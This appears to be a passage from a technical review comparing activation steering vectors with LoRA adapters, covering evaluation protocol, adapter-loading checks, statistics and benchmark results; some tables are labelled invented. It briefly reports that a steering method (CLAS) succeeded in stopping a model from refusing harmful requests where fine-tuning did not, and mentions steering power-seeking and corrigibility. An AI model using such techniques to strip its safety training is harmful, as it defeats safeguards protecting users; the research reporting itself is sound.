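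It isn't clear how much of the tuning effort for LoRA should go to choosing the rank. Alderete and colleagues kept it at 16, citing an earlier finding that rank made no difference once every linear layer had an adapter. They also cite a study of Llama 2 7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, and rank 256 matched it only for instruction tuning. A quick test of one higher rank seems worthwhile.

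Random variation can also decide a close comparison. At the usual learning rate, LoRA's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs that differed only in their random seed, about as large as the gap under study. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method found a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. A steering vector computed as a difference of means has no training seed, but it depends on the examples used. The equivalent of repeating training runs is therefore to recompute the vector from different subsets of the data, as Yang and colleagues did with five subsets of 24 examples.

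### Matching strength

A steering vector's coefficient controls the strength of its effect, and an adapter's scale or amount of training can do the same. Scaling a finished adapter takes little compute, and small changes in scale keep the direction of the effect roughly constant. More training produces a different adapter each time, which may also change the model's behaviour in other ways.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues controlled the strength of an adapter's effect by varying the number of training steps. With plain fine-tuning, the emotion grew fairly smoothly as training went on, but with DPO it changed unpredictably. Prompts gave almost no control over strength, because words such as "slightly" and "intensely" changed the perceived tone but left the amount of emotion about the same.

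A coefficient of 2 and 2,000 training steps have no unit in common. Raj makes coefficients comparable across layers and models by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / mean ‖h‖

It is better to match the two methods by their effect on the text, or to compare them over their whole range, than to match them by η. Although η can also be calculated for the shift that an adapter causes, equal values don't make a comparison fair, because two shifts of equal length can have very different effects on the text.

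The following numbers are invented. For a vector and an adapter, they give the drop in sycophantic answers and the drop in accuracy on a general knowledge test, both in percentage points.

| Setting | Reduction in sycophancy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vector, α = 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Vector, α = 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Vector, α = 3 | 30 | 7 |
| Vector, α = 4 | 40 | 15 |
| Adapter, 100 steps | 12 | 0 |
| Adapter, 200 steps | 20 | 1 |
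| Adapter, 400 steps | 27 | 2 |
| Adapter, 800 steps | 30 | 3 |

The vector wins if the methods are compared by their largest reduction, which is 40 points for the vector and 30 for the adapter. The adapter wins at an equal reduction of 30 points, because it loses 3 points of accuracy and the vector loses 7. The adapter also wins if the developer accepts a loss of at most 3 points of accuracy, since it then achieves a reduction of 30 points and the vector only 20. A developer who needs a reduction of 40 points still has to use the vector. Readers can't see these differences if a report gives only one setting per method.

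Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward emotions by taking a vector from the weights of a classifier and adding it at all layers. At a coefficient of 0.80, 92.4% of the model's free-form answers expressed the intended emotion, compared with 73.5% for an adapter after 2,048 training steps on the same source dataset. But the vector's answers scored only 2.4 out of 5 for fluency, while the adapter's scored 4.8. At a coefficient of 0.55, the vector was slightly behind the adapter on both measures, with 72.7% of answers expressing the emotion and a fluency score of 4.5. The researchers treat text that scores below 4 for fluency as a failure of the method, which rules out the stronger setting.

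Two methods that have the same effect on one measure can differ widely on another. The same researchers asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list, and it chose the intended one in 46.7% of cases with the adapter but only 1.7% with the weaker vector. The methods should therefore be matched on the measure closest to the intended use.

*AXBENCH* and SteerScope both test most vectors at 14 strengths and LoRA at one. If a vector can match the LoRA adapter's effect, a reader can still compare their side effects at the strength where it does. But a reader can't tell from either benchmark whether the adapter would have done better at half its scale.

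### Choosing the operating point

The operating point is the layer, strength and other settings used in a method's final test. When a researcher tries many settings and reports the best score, that score is usually a little too high because of luck.

Wu and colleagues guard against this by splitting the ten test instructions for each concept in half. For each concept and method, they choose the strength on five instructions and report the score on the other five. Yang and colleagues choose the strength with the highest average score over the full evaluation set for each method, and acknowledge that this may introduce "some optimism".

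A rough calculation shows how much picking the best-scoring strength inflates its score. If 14 strengths were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best would appear about 1.7 standard errors better than the average. Suppose scores for single responses, on the benchmarks' scale from 0 to 2, have a standard deviation of 0.7. With five responses per strength, as in *AXBENCH*, luck would add about 0.5 to the best score, so testing on other instructions is essential. SteerScope averages over 500 concepts with 10 instructions each, and with those 5,000 responses per strength, luck would add only about 0.02. The inflation in SteerScope is therefore probably small, although it can only benefit methods with several strengths to choose from.

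Testing on new instructions removes the effect of picking a strength that scored well by luck, but a method with more strengths to choose from still has an advantage. *AXBENCH* uses the best of 14 strengths for each concept's vector, while the adapter has only one. SteerScope gives vectors less of this advantage because it uses one strength for all 500 concepts.

Alderete and colleagues had this selection problem themselves. In an early search, they compared LoRA's learning rates on the test data and found an apparent gain of 1.04 to 1.34 points. They estimated that picking the best rate on the test data could by itself have produced a gain of 1.03 points, and they repeated the search on validation data.

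Raj separates the decisions further by building the vector from one set of examples and using a second set to choose the layer with the largest effect on the target behaviour. Raj then chooses the strength with the largest effect among those that keep the accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit. The vector, layer and strength then stay fixed for the final test, which uses new examples. Across 109 settings chosen this way, the probability of the intended answer shifted by an average of 0.125 on the validation examples and 0.124 on the new ones.

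The limits on side effects held less reliably. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 23 of 24 settings kept their effect on the target behaviour, but only 9 also stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did both. Some of the failures may come from Raj's cautious criterion, which counts a setting as failing if a loss beyond the limit is still statistically plausible. Even so, a researcher who claims that a side effect stays below a limit has to check that claim on new questions too.

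### Controls and what they rule out

A change in behaviour after an intervention doesn't show that the intended part of the intervention caused it. Five controls narrow down the explanations:

- The untouched model, on the same prompts and with the same sampling settings, shows how much of the behaviour was there already. Without it, a model that rarely flatters anyone could look like a success for steering.
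- A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer, rules out that any push of that size would have done the job.
- A vector from shuffled labels comes from the same examples and the same procedure, but chance decides which member of each pair counts as positive. It rules out that the topic or format of the examples was enough.
- An adapter trained on neutral data, with the same settings and number of steps, rules out that fine-tuning on any text of this kind would have had the same effect.
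- A prompt that asks for the behaviour rules out that the change requires access to the model's internals.

Raj ran the two vector controls 20 times each at all 109 settings. A third control used random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, which is stricter than matching the real vector's length. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, and no type of control averaged more than 0.014 in any of the four models.

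Comparing the real vector with the average control is not enough, because random vectors can push the behaviour in either direction and cancel out. Raj also checked whether the real vector beat nearly all of the 20 individual controls. It did at 96% of the settings for random vectors of equal length, but at only 72.5% for shuffled labels. Shuffled labels are the harder control because a shuffled vector still consists of real differences between the examples. It can keep part of the intended direction by chance, and rescaling it to full length strengthens that part. SteerScope's "Random" control is also a shuffled-label control, since it divides the examples at random and takes the difference of means.

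SteerScope has no equivalent control for adapters, although they need one just as much. Fine-tuning discards the negative examples, which have the same writer as the positive ones and a similar length. They can serve as neutral data if they are ordinary answers that merely lack the concept. This doesn't work for sycophancy, where the negative examples show the opposite behaviour. The neutral data for sycophancy should be everyday questions and answers from the same writer, in which the user gives no opinion.

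Alderete and colleagues used LoRA to train their text-generating model to write a one-sentence reason after each safety verdict, which improved its accuracy by 4.0 points. As a control, they trained it to write a sentence of the same length without any content. This did not improve accuracy, so the longer training text alone could not explain the gain.

The prompt needs tuning as well. Yang and colleagues tested a fixed sentence and a prompt that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated for each concept. On Gemma 2 2B, the generated prompt raised the concept grade by 0.96, compared with 0.77 for the fixed sentence, and reduced relevance to the user's instruction much less. A researcher who tries only the fixed sentence will make vectors and adapters look better than they are compared with prompting.

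### A compact protocol

1. Before any run, fix the measure of the target behaviour, the measures of side effects and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Build both interventions from one pool of examples and record which part each method uses. If the question is about the form of the intervention, add a vector trained with the adapter's loss on the adapter's examples.
3. Set aside validation prompts for choosing settings and test prompts for the final result.
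4. On the validation prompts, search over layers and strengths for the vector, over learning rates, steps and at least two ranks for the adapter, and over several wordings for the prompt. Give the vector and the adapter the same number of settings or the same computing time.
5. Measure the target behaviour and the side effects at several coefficients for the vector and several scales or training lengths for the adapter.
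6. Choose operating points with equal target effect, or with the largest effect within a fixed limit on side effects, and change nothing afterwards.
7. Check that the vector and the adapter are really active, then run them and the controls on the test prompts. Repeat with several training seeds for the adapter and several subsets of examples for the vector.
8. Publish the full curves along with the chosen points and their confidence intervals. Call two methods equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin from step 1.

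## Loading the intervention and testing it on held-out prompts

A low training loss doesn't show that an adapter works in the model a researcher later tests. The training program computes the loss on its own copy of the model, but the test usually runs in another program, which loads a fresh copy of the base model, reads the adapter from a file and combines the two. In addition, the loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a response from the correct earlier tokens, whereas in normal use the model continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes.

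Some loading failures produce no error message. Hu and colleagues initialise LoRA's B matrix to zero, so if the trained weights aren't loaded, the adapter adds BAx = 0 to the output of each layer it modifies. The model then behaves exactly like the base model, and a researcher who doesn't notice the failure will report that fine-tuning had no effect.

### Loading an adapter

The steps below use the function names of PEFT, an open-source library for training and loading adapters.

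1. Load the same base model as in training. BA is a correction to one particular W. The plain and instruction-tuned versions of a model usually have matrices of the same shape, so an adapter for one loads onto the other without an error. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* recommends loading the base model with the same code as in training.
2. Read the saved adapter instead of creating a new one. `PeftModel.from_pretrained` reads the file, while `get_peft_model` makes a fresh adapter with B at zero. Hugging Face lists using the second function to load a trained adapter as a common error.
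3. Check that the names match. Every matrix in the file has a name, such as `layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.lora_A.weight`, and the software copies it into the part of the model with that name. If the names differ by even a prefix, the model keeps its starting values there. Such a gap is a missing key, and a matrix in the file with no place in the model is an unexpected key. The Transformers library warned only about unexpected keys in adapters until Hugging Face added a warning for missing ones. PyTorch's *validate missing and unexpected for lora*, a function in the torchtune library, checks both.
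4. Apply the scale used in training. This is α/r in the original method and α/√r in a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA. With α = 16 and r = 64, the two scales are 0.25 and 2, so confusing them makes the adapter eight times too strong or too weak. PEFT takes the choice from the adapter's configuration file, but code that multiplies B and A by hand has to supply it.
5. Switch the model to evaluation mode. Otherwise dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, may stay on and change the output from run to run. Sampling also needs a fixed random seed if the run has to be repeatable.
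6. Use the same numerical precision. Researchers often train adapters on a base model whose weights they have rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Loading the base in 16 bits gives a slightly different W from the one that the adapter learned to correct.
7. Use the same chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A different template or system prompt gives the adapter inputs unlike those it trained on.
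8. Decide whether to merge. Hugging Face's guide to LoRA notes that `merge_and_unload` returns the merged model, which the code must assign to a variable and use. Loading the adapter again onto a merged model would apply it twice.

Merging can also lose small changes. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5. A separate adapter keeps that change because the model adds the adapter's output to W's output, rather than adding the adapter's weights to W.

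The test should use the same serving software as the finished product. vLLM, a program for running models at high speed, can hold one base model and several adapters at once. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that each request selects an adapter by name, as if it were a separate model. A request that names the base model gets the base model's answer, without an error. The server can list its loaded adapters, but the list doesn't show which one was used for a given request. One server setting restricts adapters to certain modules, which would disable part of an adapter trained on additional modules. Another option replaces an adapter's weights under the same name, so the name doesn't identify the version.

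Other loading failures corrupt the model's output instead of leaving it unchanged. Mixture-of-experts models split a layer's MLP into several smaller ones, and their adapters come in two file layouts. In the mode that accepts both, vLLM doesn't check whether the user has declared the right layout. If the declaration is wrong, the adapter loads without an error, but the model produces garbage text. If an adapter uses a new output layer, such as a classifier, and the developer forgets to save that layer, the software creates another with random weights the next time the adapter is loaded.

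### Four checks on the adapter

The first check is to count the B matrices across all layers that aren't zero, which should match the number of weight matrices that had an adapter in training. A few variants need this check on the product BA instead. MiCA, for example, starts with A at zero and a fixed, non-zero B, so B would pass the check even without any training. An adapter with non-zero weights can also be switched off. The `get_layer_status` function, described in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, lists which adapters are enabled, active and merged in each layer.

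The next check is to run one prompt with the adapter on and off and compare the logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. The logits should differ between the two runs, and those with the adapter off should match those of a separately loaded base model. Comparing generated text is less sensitive, because a small change in the logits can leave the most likely token the same. Hugging Face's *Helper methods* includes a tool that temporarily multiplies an adapter's scale, and multiplying by 0 turns the adapter off. One can test the check itself on an untrained adapter with random, non-zero matrices, which PEFT can create for debugging.

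Reproducing the loss on a training batch is a stricter check than seeing whether the logits changed, since a wrong scale or base model changes them too. At the end of training, the researcher switches the model to evaluation mode, computes the loss on one batch and saves both the batch and the result. The loss in the training log is unsuitable for this comparison because it usually includes dropout and comes from before the last update. Suppose the loss was 1.90 for the base model and 1.10 after training. If the freshly loaded model also gives 1.10, loading almost certainly worked. If it gives 1.90, the adapter is inactive, and 1.50 would suggest a wrong scale or missing layers. The batch should be saved as text and formatted with the test program's own chat template, because saved token IDs would hide a template error.

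The last check, for merged adapters only, compares the logits before and after merging, which should agree closely. Hugging Face warns of small rounding differences when the base model is quantised (stored at reduced precision), but these should be tiny compared with the difference between the logits with the adapter on and off.

### The same checks for a steering vector

Steering code usually relies on a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain layer and can change that layer's output. If the hook never runs, the model behaves like the base model, as it does when an adapter isn't loaded. Fast serving software can cause this by running a compiled copy of the model that bypasses the hook. A counter inside the hook shows whether it runs.

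Recording the residual stream at every layer, with steering on and off for the same text, shows where the vector enters. The two recordings should be identical before the steered layer. At that layer, they should differ by αv at the steered tokens and match at earlier tokens. The differences spread in later layers because those layers process the changed stream.

The layer needs this check because papers number layers differently. Raj counts from 0 and steers after the numbered block. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, also count from 0 but steer before the block. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, count from 1. All three use a "layer 16" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

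| Work | First layer | Where the vector enters | Blocks before "layer 16" steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | 0 | After the block | 17 |
| Bodin and colleagues | 0 | Before the block | 16 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1 | After the block, if the hook changes its output | 16 |

In the Transformers library, the list of hidden states begins with the token embeddings, so entry 16 is the residual stream after 16 blocks. The library numbers blocks from zero, so a hook on the output of block 16 acts after 17 blocks. A researcher who extracts a vector from entry 16 and adds it with that hook will apply it one block too late. The mistake is hard to notice because neighbouring layers are often similar enough for the vector to still work, only less well.

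Token positions can be off by one too. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt. Steering that starts at the first generated token therefore cannot affect a single-letter multiple-choice answer, although it can still change a long answer. Bodin and colleagues avoid this problem by steering the last prompt token and every generated token.

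Finally, removing the hook should restore the base model's logits. Hooks left in place can accumulate, so if a program tests α = 1, 2 and 3 in turn without removing any, the third run has a total strength of 6. This check is also essential in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, because their "preventative" method uses a vector during fine-tuning but not during the test. The method adds a vector for an unwanted trait so that training shifts the weights less towards that trait. A hook left on during the test would add the trait they want to suppress.

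### Three levels of held-out test

Once both interventions are active and their settings are fixed, the researcher can test them on the held-out prompts. The easiest test uses new prompts from the same source. Raj uses 200 such prompts for myopic reward, a preference for short-term gains.

A random split doesn't guarantee that the test prompts are new. Datasets written from templates often repeat a question with only a name or number changed. If one version is in the training set and another is in the test set, a LoRA adapter can succeed on the test prompt by memorising the answer. A steering vector computed as a difference of means probably benefits less because it averages over all the examples, so near-duplicates may also bias the comparison in LoRA's favour. The researcher should group prompts by the claim they contain and put each group entirely on one side of the split. Searching for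 long shared word sequences finds some duplicates, and comparing text embeddings, which place passages of similar meaning close together, can find reworded ones.

A harder test changes the phrasing or format. If every training prompt has the form "I believe that 18 − 12 = 5. What do you think?", a test prompt might be "My teacher marked 18 − 12 = 5 as wrong. That's unfair, isn't it?" Another might require a yes or no instead of a letter. An intervention that works only after "I believe" depends on a cue in the wording. Prompts from another dataset or author usually differ in several of these ways at once.

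The third level replaces multiple choice with free generation. A multiple-choice test measures one prediction, while a free answer may contain hundreds of tokens, with steering active at each. Raj tested three behaviours in four models, using 24 prompts per behaviour. The models answered each prompt with negative steering, no steering and positive steering. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4. The vectors and settings came from multiple-choice data.

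| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Negative steering reduced refusal, but positive steering didn't increase it. Both directions increased hallucination by the same small amount, although negative steering was meant to reduce it. Steering that works on multiple-choice questions therefore may not have the same effect on written answers.

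Free generation also exposed failures that a choice between two options can't show. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, a steered answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed these sets before rating. All 12 were from Llama 3.1, with seven of 24 prompts affected under negative refusal steering and five of 24 under positive hallucination steering. Excluding them from the ratings is reasonable, but a comparison should count them as failures elsewhere, because a model that fails to finish 7 of 24 answers isn't usable.

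### Errors by language-model judges

Language models that rate free answers make mistakes. Suppose a share p of the answers is sycophantic, and the judge correctly identifies a share s of these but also labels a share f of the others as sycophantic. The measured rate is then

sp + f(1 − p)

If the judge correctly flags 90% of outputs that show the behaviour (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't (f = 0.1), true rates of 60% and 40% are measured as 58% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the method with the higher true rate still scores higher because the judge has the same error rates for both methods.

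Judge errors are a worse problem when their rates differ between the two methods. Suppose both methods have a true rate of 50%, but the adapter's brisk style leads the judge to miss more of its flattery, with s = 0.7 instead of 0.9. The measured rates are then 50% for steering and 40% for the adapter, so the adapter appears 10 points better when the two are equal. Using more prompts would make this false result look more certain.

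Raj hid from the judge which method produced each answer. This helps, but the style of an answer can still influence the rating. The researcher therefore needs human ratings for a sample of answers from each method to compare the judge's error rates between methods. Raj acknowledges having no such ratings. This matters especially for the hallucination result, because the judge may have given higher scores to text that steering had damaged, whatever the steering direction. Tang and colleagues checked some of their judges' labels by hand to separate real compliance with harmful requests from incoherent text.

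### A paired comparison on 200 prompts

Suppose a model answers the same 200 held-out prompts twice, once with a steering vector and once with a LoRA adapter, and human raters mark every answer as sycophantic or not. The counts below are invented.

| | Adapter sycophantic | Adapter not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Vector sycophantic | 48 | 34 |
| Vector not sycophantic | 18 | 100 |

The vector gave 48 + 34 = 82 sycophantic answers (41%) and the adapter gave 48 + 18 = 66 (33%), so the adapter's rate is 8 points lower. To find the uncertainty in this difference, we give each prompt a value d of 1 if only the vector gave a sycophantic answer, −1 if only the adapter did, and 0 if both or neither did.

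mean of d = (34 − 18)/200 = 0.08

standard error = √[((34 + 18)/200 − 0.08²)/200] ≈ 0.036

95% confidence interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.036 ≈ 0.01 to 0.15

The data are thus compatible with an advantage of anywhere from 1 to 15 points. If we ignored the pairing and treated the two methods as if they had been tested on different prompts, the standard error would be 0.048 and the interval would run from −1.4 to 17.4 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some prompts produce flattery under both methods and others under neither, and subtracting one method's score from the other's on each prompt removes this shared variation.

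Raj gets such intervals from a paired bootstrap, which also works for scores that aren't yes or no. A program draws 200 prompts at random from the 200, with repeats allowed, and keeps both methods' results for each prompt together. It computes the difference between the methods, repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If the 200 prompts are 50 claims in four wordings each, the program should draw claims and keep all four wordings of each together, since four versions of one claim provide less information than four separate claims.

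Both calculations leave out the variation between training seeds. If the adapter's rate of sycophancy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined standard error for one run is √(3.6² + 3²) ≈ 4.7 points, and the interval widens to about −1 to 17, which includes zero. Averaging over five seeds would narrow it to roughly 0.5 to 15.5. Tang and colleagues report single runs without confidence intervals and acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude from the shape of their curves.

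## How strongly each method changes the target behaviour

In most direct comparisons, a LoRA adapter changes the target behaviour more than an extracted vector does, and a trained vector changes it almost as much as the adapter. But one group reports that extracted vectors changed truthfulness and three other behaviours more than LoRA did. Most of the models in these comparisons have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion.

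### The AXBENCH ranking

Wu and colleagues compared the methods at four sites, layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each site. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and code with syntax errors, come from labels that language models wrote for the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Since a feature is a direction in activation space, it can also serve as a steering vector, and Wu and colleagues tested features this way in the benchmark.

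Each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary user requests. The scores are averages of the harmonic mean described earlier, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
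| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Trained vector, plain loss | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

LoReFT trains a low-rank edit of the activations that depends on the input. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. At test time it adds that direction with a fixed coefficient, so it is a trained steering vector. ReFT-r1 matched LoRA at layer 10 of the smaller model and slightly beat it at layer 20 of the larger one, but scored well below LoRA at the later layer of each model. The full fine-tuning scores cover only 20 concepts on the smaller model, so their average of 0.676 isn't comparable with the other averages.

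The difference of means scored about 39% as much as LoRA, apparently because most vectors failed to bring the concept into the text rather than because steering damaged it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the test at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and got almost the same score, 0.180. At the best steering strength, the answers earned 1.92 out of 2 for relevance and 1.19 for fluency, but only 0.18 for the presence of the concept. A minority of vectors worked quite well, with an average score of 1.0 on the 90 of 500 concepts that scored above zero.

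Raising the strength further doesn't fix this. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, every increase made the answers less relevant to the request. At the earlier layers, the concept's presence in the answers rose at first and then fell.

### Better-chosen autoencoder features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that sparse autoencoders perform better than this benchmark suggested. They labelled the features differently, using posts that users had tagged by topic on 11 Stack Exchange forums, which covered subjects such as law, cooking and sports. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted a tag such as "baseball". They discarded features that were unlikely to influence the model's output, according to a separate score, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

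Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, choosing the strength separately for each pair from 20 values. For several forums, the average score was about equal to the LoRA score in *AXBENCH*. Prompting still did better. As a check, they tested 100 random features with their original labels. These scored about as poorly as before, so the improvement doesn't come from a more lenient test.

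However, they took the LoRA score from the earlier benchmark and didn't train any adapters on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, probably because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the concepts for which they found a good direction, whereas Wu and colleagues chose each concept before looking for a direction. A developer who wants less sycophancy also starts with a fixed concept and can't replace it with one that steers better.

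### Training the vector instead of extracting it

The largest difference within steering is between extracted and trained vectors. Gröger and colleagues compared the two on nine behaviours and 18 models from seven families. Their trained version, called a shift adapter, adds one vector per layer at every token position. They trained it for 200 steps on 400 instructions. They compared it with three kinds of extracted vector: the difference of means, the first principal component of the same differences, and the change in activations caused by a few worked examples in the prompt. They added each kind either at the best single layer or at every layer, and used 200 separate instructions to choose its strength from five values.

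The final test used 800 more instructions. For the four traits at the top of the table, the score is the gain in the behaviour over the original model, which scores 0. For the rest, the score is the share of answers that are exactly right.

| Behaviour | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answering in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Talking like a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
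| Grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copying the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Returning the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Conditional echo | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Letter cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Lookup table | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The gap closes only for bullet points. For French and the two personas, the extracted vectors did no better than the unmodified model. The comparison even favours extraction slightly, because Gröger and colleagues picked the best of the six extracted variants by its score on the test instructions. However, they tested only five strengths, and some extracted vectors might have done better at a value in between.

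The tests on these behaviours compared only two kinds of vector, but the same researchers also compared trained vectors with LoRA adapters. On 17 multiple-choice and classification tasks that test knowledge and reasoning, the trained vectors reached an average accuracy of 0.746 and rank-8 adapters 0.745, up from 0.620 for the original models. On the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, the vectors scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914. LoRA's advantage there is small but statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.072). Most of it comes from relevance, since both methods brought the concept into the text about equally often. The similar performance of the two methods is consistent with another of the researchers' results, that replacing what each adapter adds with its average over many inputs kept 85% of the gain on the 17 tasks.

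### Ten examples per task

The experiments above all used dozens or hundreds of example responses. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) uses only ten. Its 11 tasks include step-by-step arithmetic, translation into Chinese and French, writing positive film reviews, and writing code in C++ instead of Python. The prompt never mentions the task, so the behaviour has to come from the intervention alone.

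Their method, CLAS, keeps an extracted direction d and trains the coefficient:

h' = h + (c·h + c₀)d

The number in brackets replaces α. It depends on the activation h, so the push can be strong at one token and weak or reversed at the next. CLAS learns c and c₀ for each layer with the usual fine-tuning loss. This is nearly a rank-1 adapter in which B is fixed to a known direction and only A is trained, so only half of the adapter has to be learned from the ten examples.

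The table gives the average accuracy in percent on ten of the tasks.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS | 86.3 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 58.3 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 78.8 | 77.9 | 82.9 | 62.4 |
| ReFT, rank 1 | 76.8 | 84.9 | 73.7 | 65.1 |
| Fixed coefficient | 64.0 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 52.5 |

Ordinary steering with a fixed coefficient scored lower than LoRA on all four models. CLAS scored clearly higher than LoRA on two models and lower on the smallest. On Llama 3.1 8B the two were effectively tied, since their 0.6-point difference is too small to detect with 50 prompts per task. On the eleventh task, stopping the model from refusing harmful requests, only the two steering methods succeeded. Ten examples were apparently too few for either fine-tuning method to overcome the model's safety training.

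The steering methods also used 50 to 200 prompts per task with labels for whether the concept was present. LoRA can't use these labels, so the methods weren't compared on quite the same data. Hsu and colleagues point out that such labels cost much less than written responses, so a developer may not mind the difference.

Fixed coefficients did well on tasks that need the same steering throughout the answer. They reached 86.0% for positive reviews and 81.8% for pompous vocabulary, compared with 87.5% and 77.0% for CLAS. They did much worse than CLAS on step-by-step arithmetic (42.0% against 76.0%) and translation (43.3% against 65.0%).

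In a control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a random direction with a fixed coefficient scored 24.7% over all 11 tasks. A random direction with a trained coefficient scored 63.1%, and an extracted direction with a trained coefficient scored 83.6%. Training the coefficient therefore accounts for much of the improvement, so CLAS supports combining steering with fine-tuning more than replacing fine-tuning with steering.

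### An experiment in which steering beats LoRA

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found the opposite ranking with extracted vectors. They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They also tested power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction by people), which a language model scored from 1 to 4.

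They also measured what each intervention cost on four unrelated benchmarks: IFBench for following instructions, ARC for science questions, HellaSwag for common sense and GSM8K for arithmetic word problems. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Truthful | Power | Wealth | Corrigible | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.1 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
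| LoRA | 55.4 | 2.31 | 1.89 | 2.68 | 16.8 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 29.0 |
| CAA | 76.8 | 2.49 | 2.10 | 2.79 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 3.22 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 3.19 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

CAA raised truthfulness by 30.7 points and LoRA by 9.3. Average accuracy on the four other benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 20.3 with CAA and to 34.2 with LoRA. CAA's drop was so large partly because Luo and colleagues set each vector's strength to maximise its effect on the target behaviour, regardless of its effect on the other benchmarks.

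SKOP, the paper's own method, largely avoids this drawback. It starts from query steering, which adds a difference-of-means vector r to the attention queries in each layer. As in the backdoor task, this changes the attention to each earlier token by an amount that depends on the token's key, and it often draws attention away from the few tokens that matter. In one arithmetic problem, the steered model's output included a complaint that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

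SKOP therefore does the following:

1. On ordinary tasks, find the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of each attention head's attention. (A head is one of several units that compute attention in parallel.)
2. Compare the keys of these tokens with the keys of all the others, and find the main directions in which they differ.
3. Remove those directions from r in the 20% of heads where r disturbs attention most. The other heads keep the original vector.

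An ablation on these heads supports the explanation. The part of r that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness but only 21% of the loss on HellaSwag and GSM8K. SKOP outperformed LoRA on all eight measures. It also did so on Gemma 9B, though by a smaller margin in truthfulness (74.8 against 70.8, both up from 67.5).

The steering effect weakened less in long prompts with SKOP than with plain query steering. When Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks, plain query steering succeeded in 88.5% of cases with 1,000 tokens of context but only 36.4% with 16,000. SKOP's success rate fell from 84.6% to 71.6% over the same increase in context.

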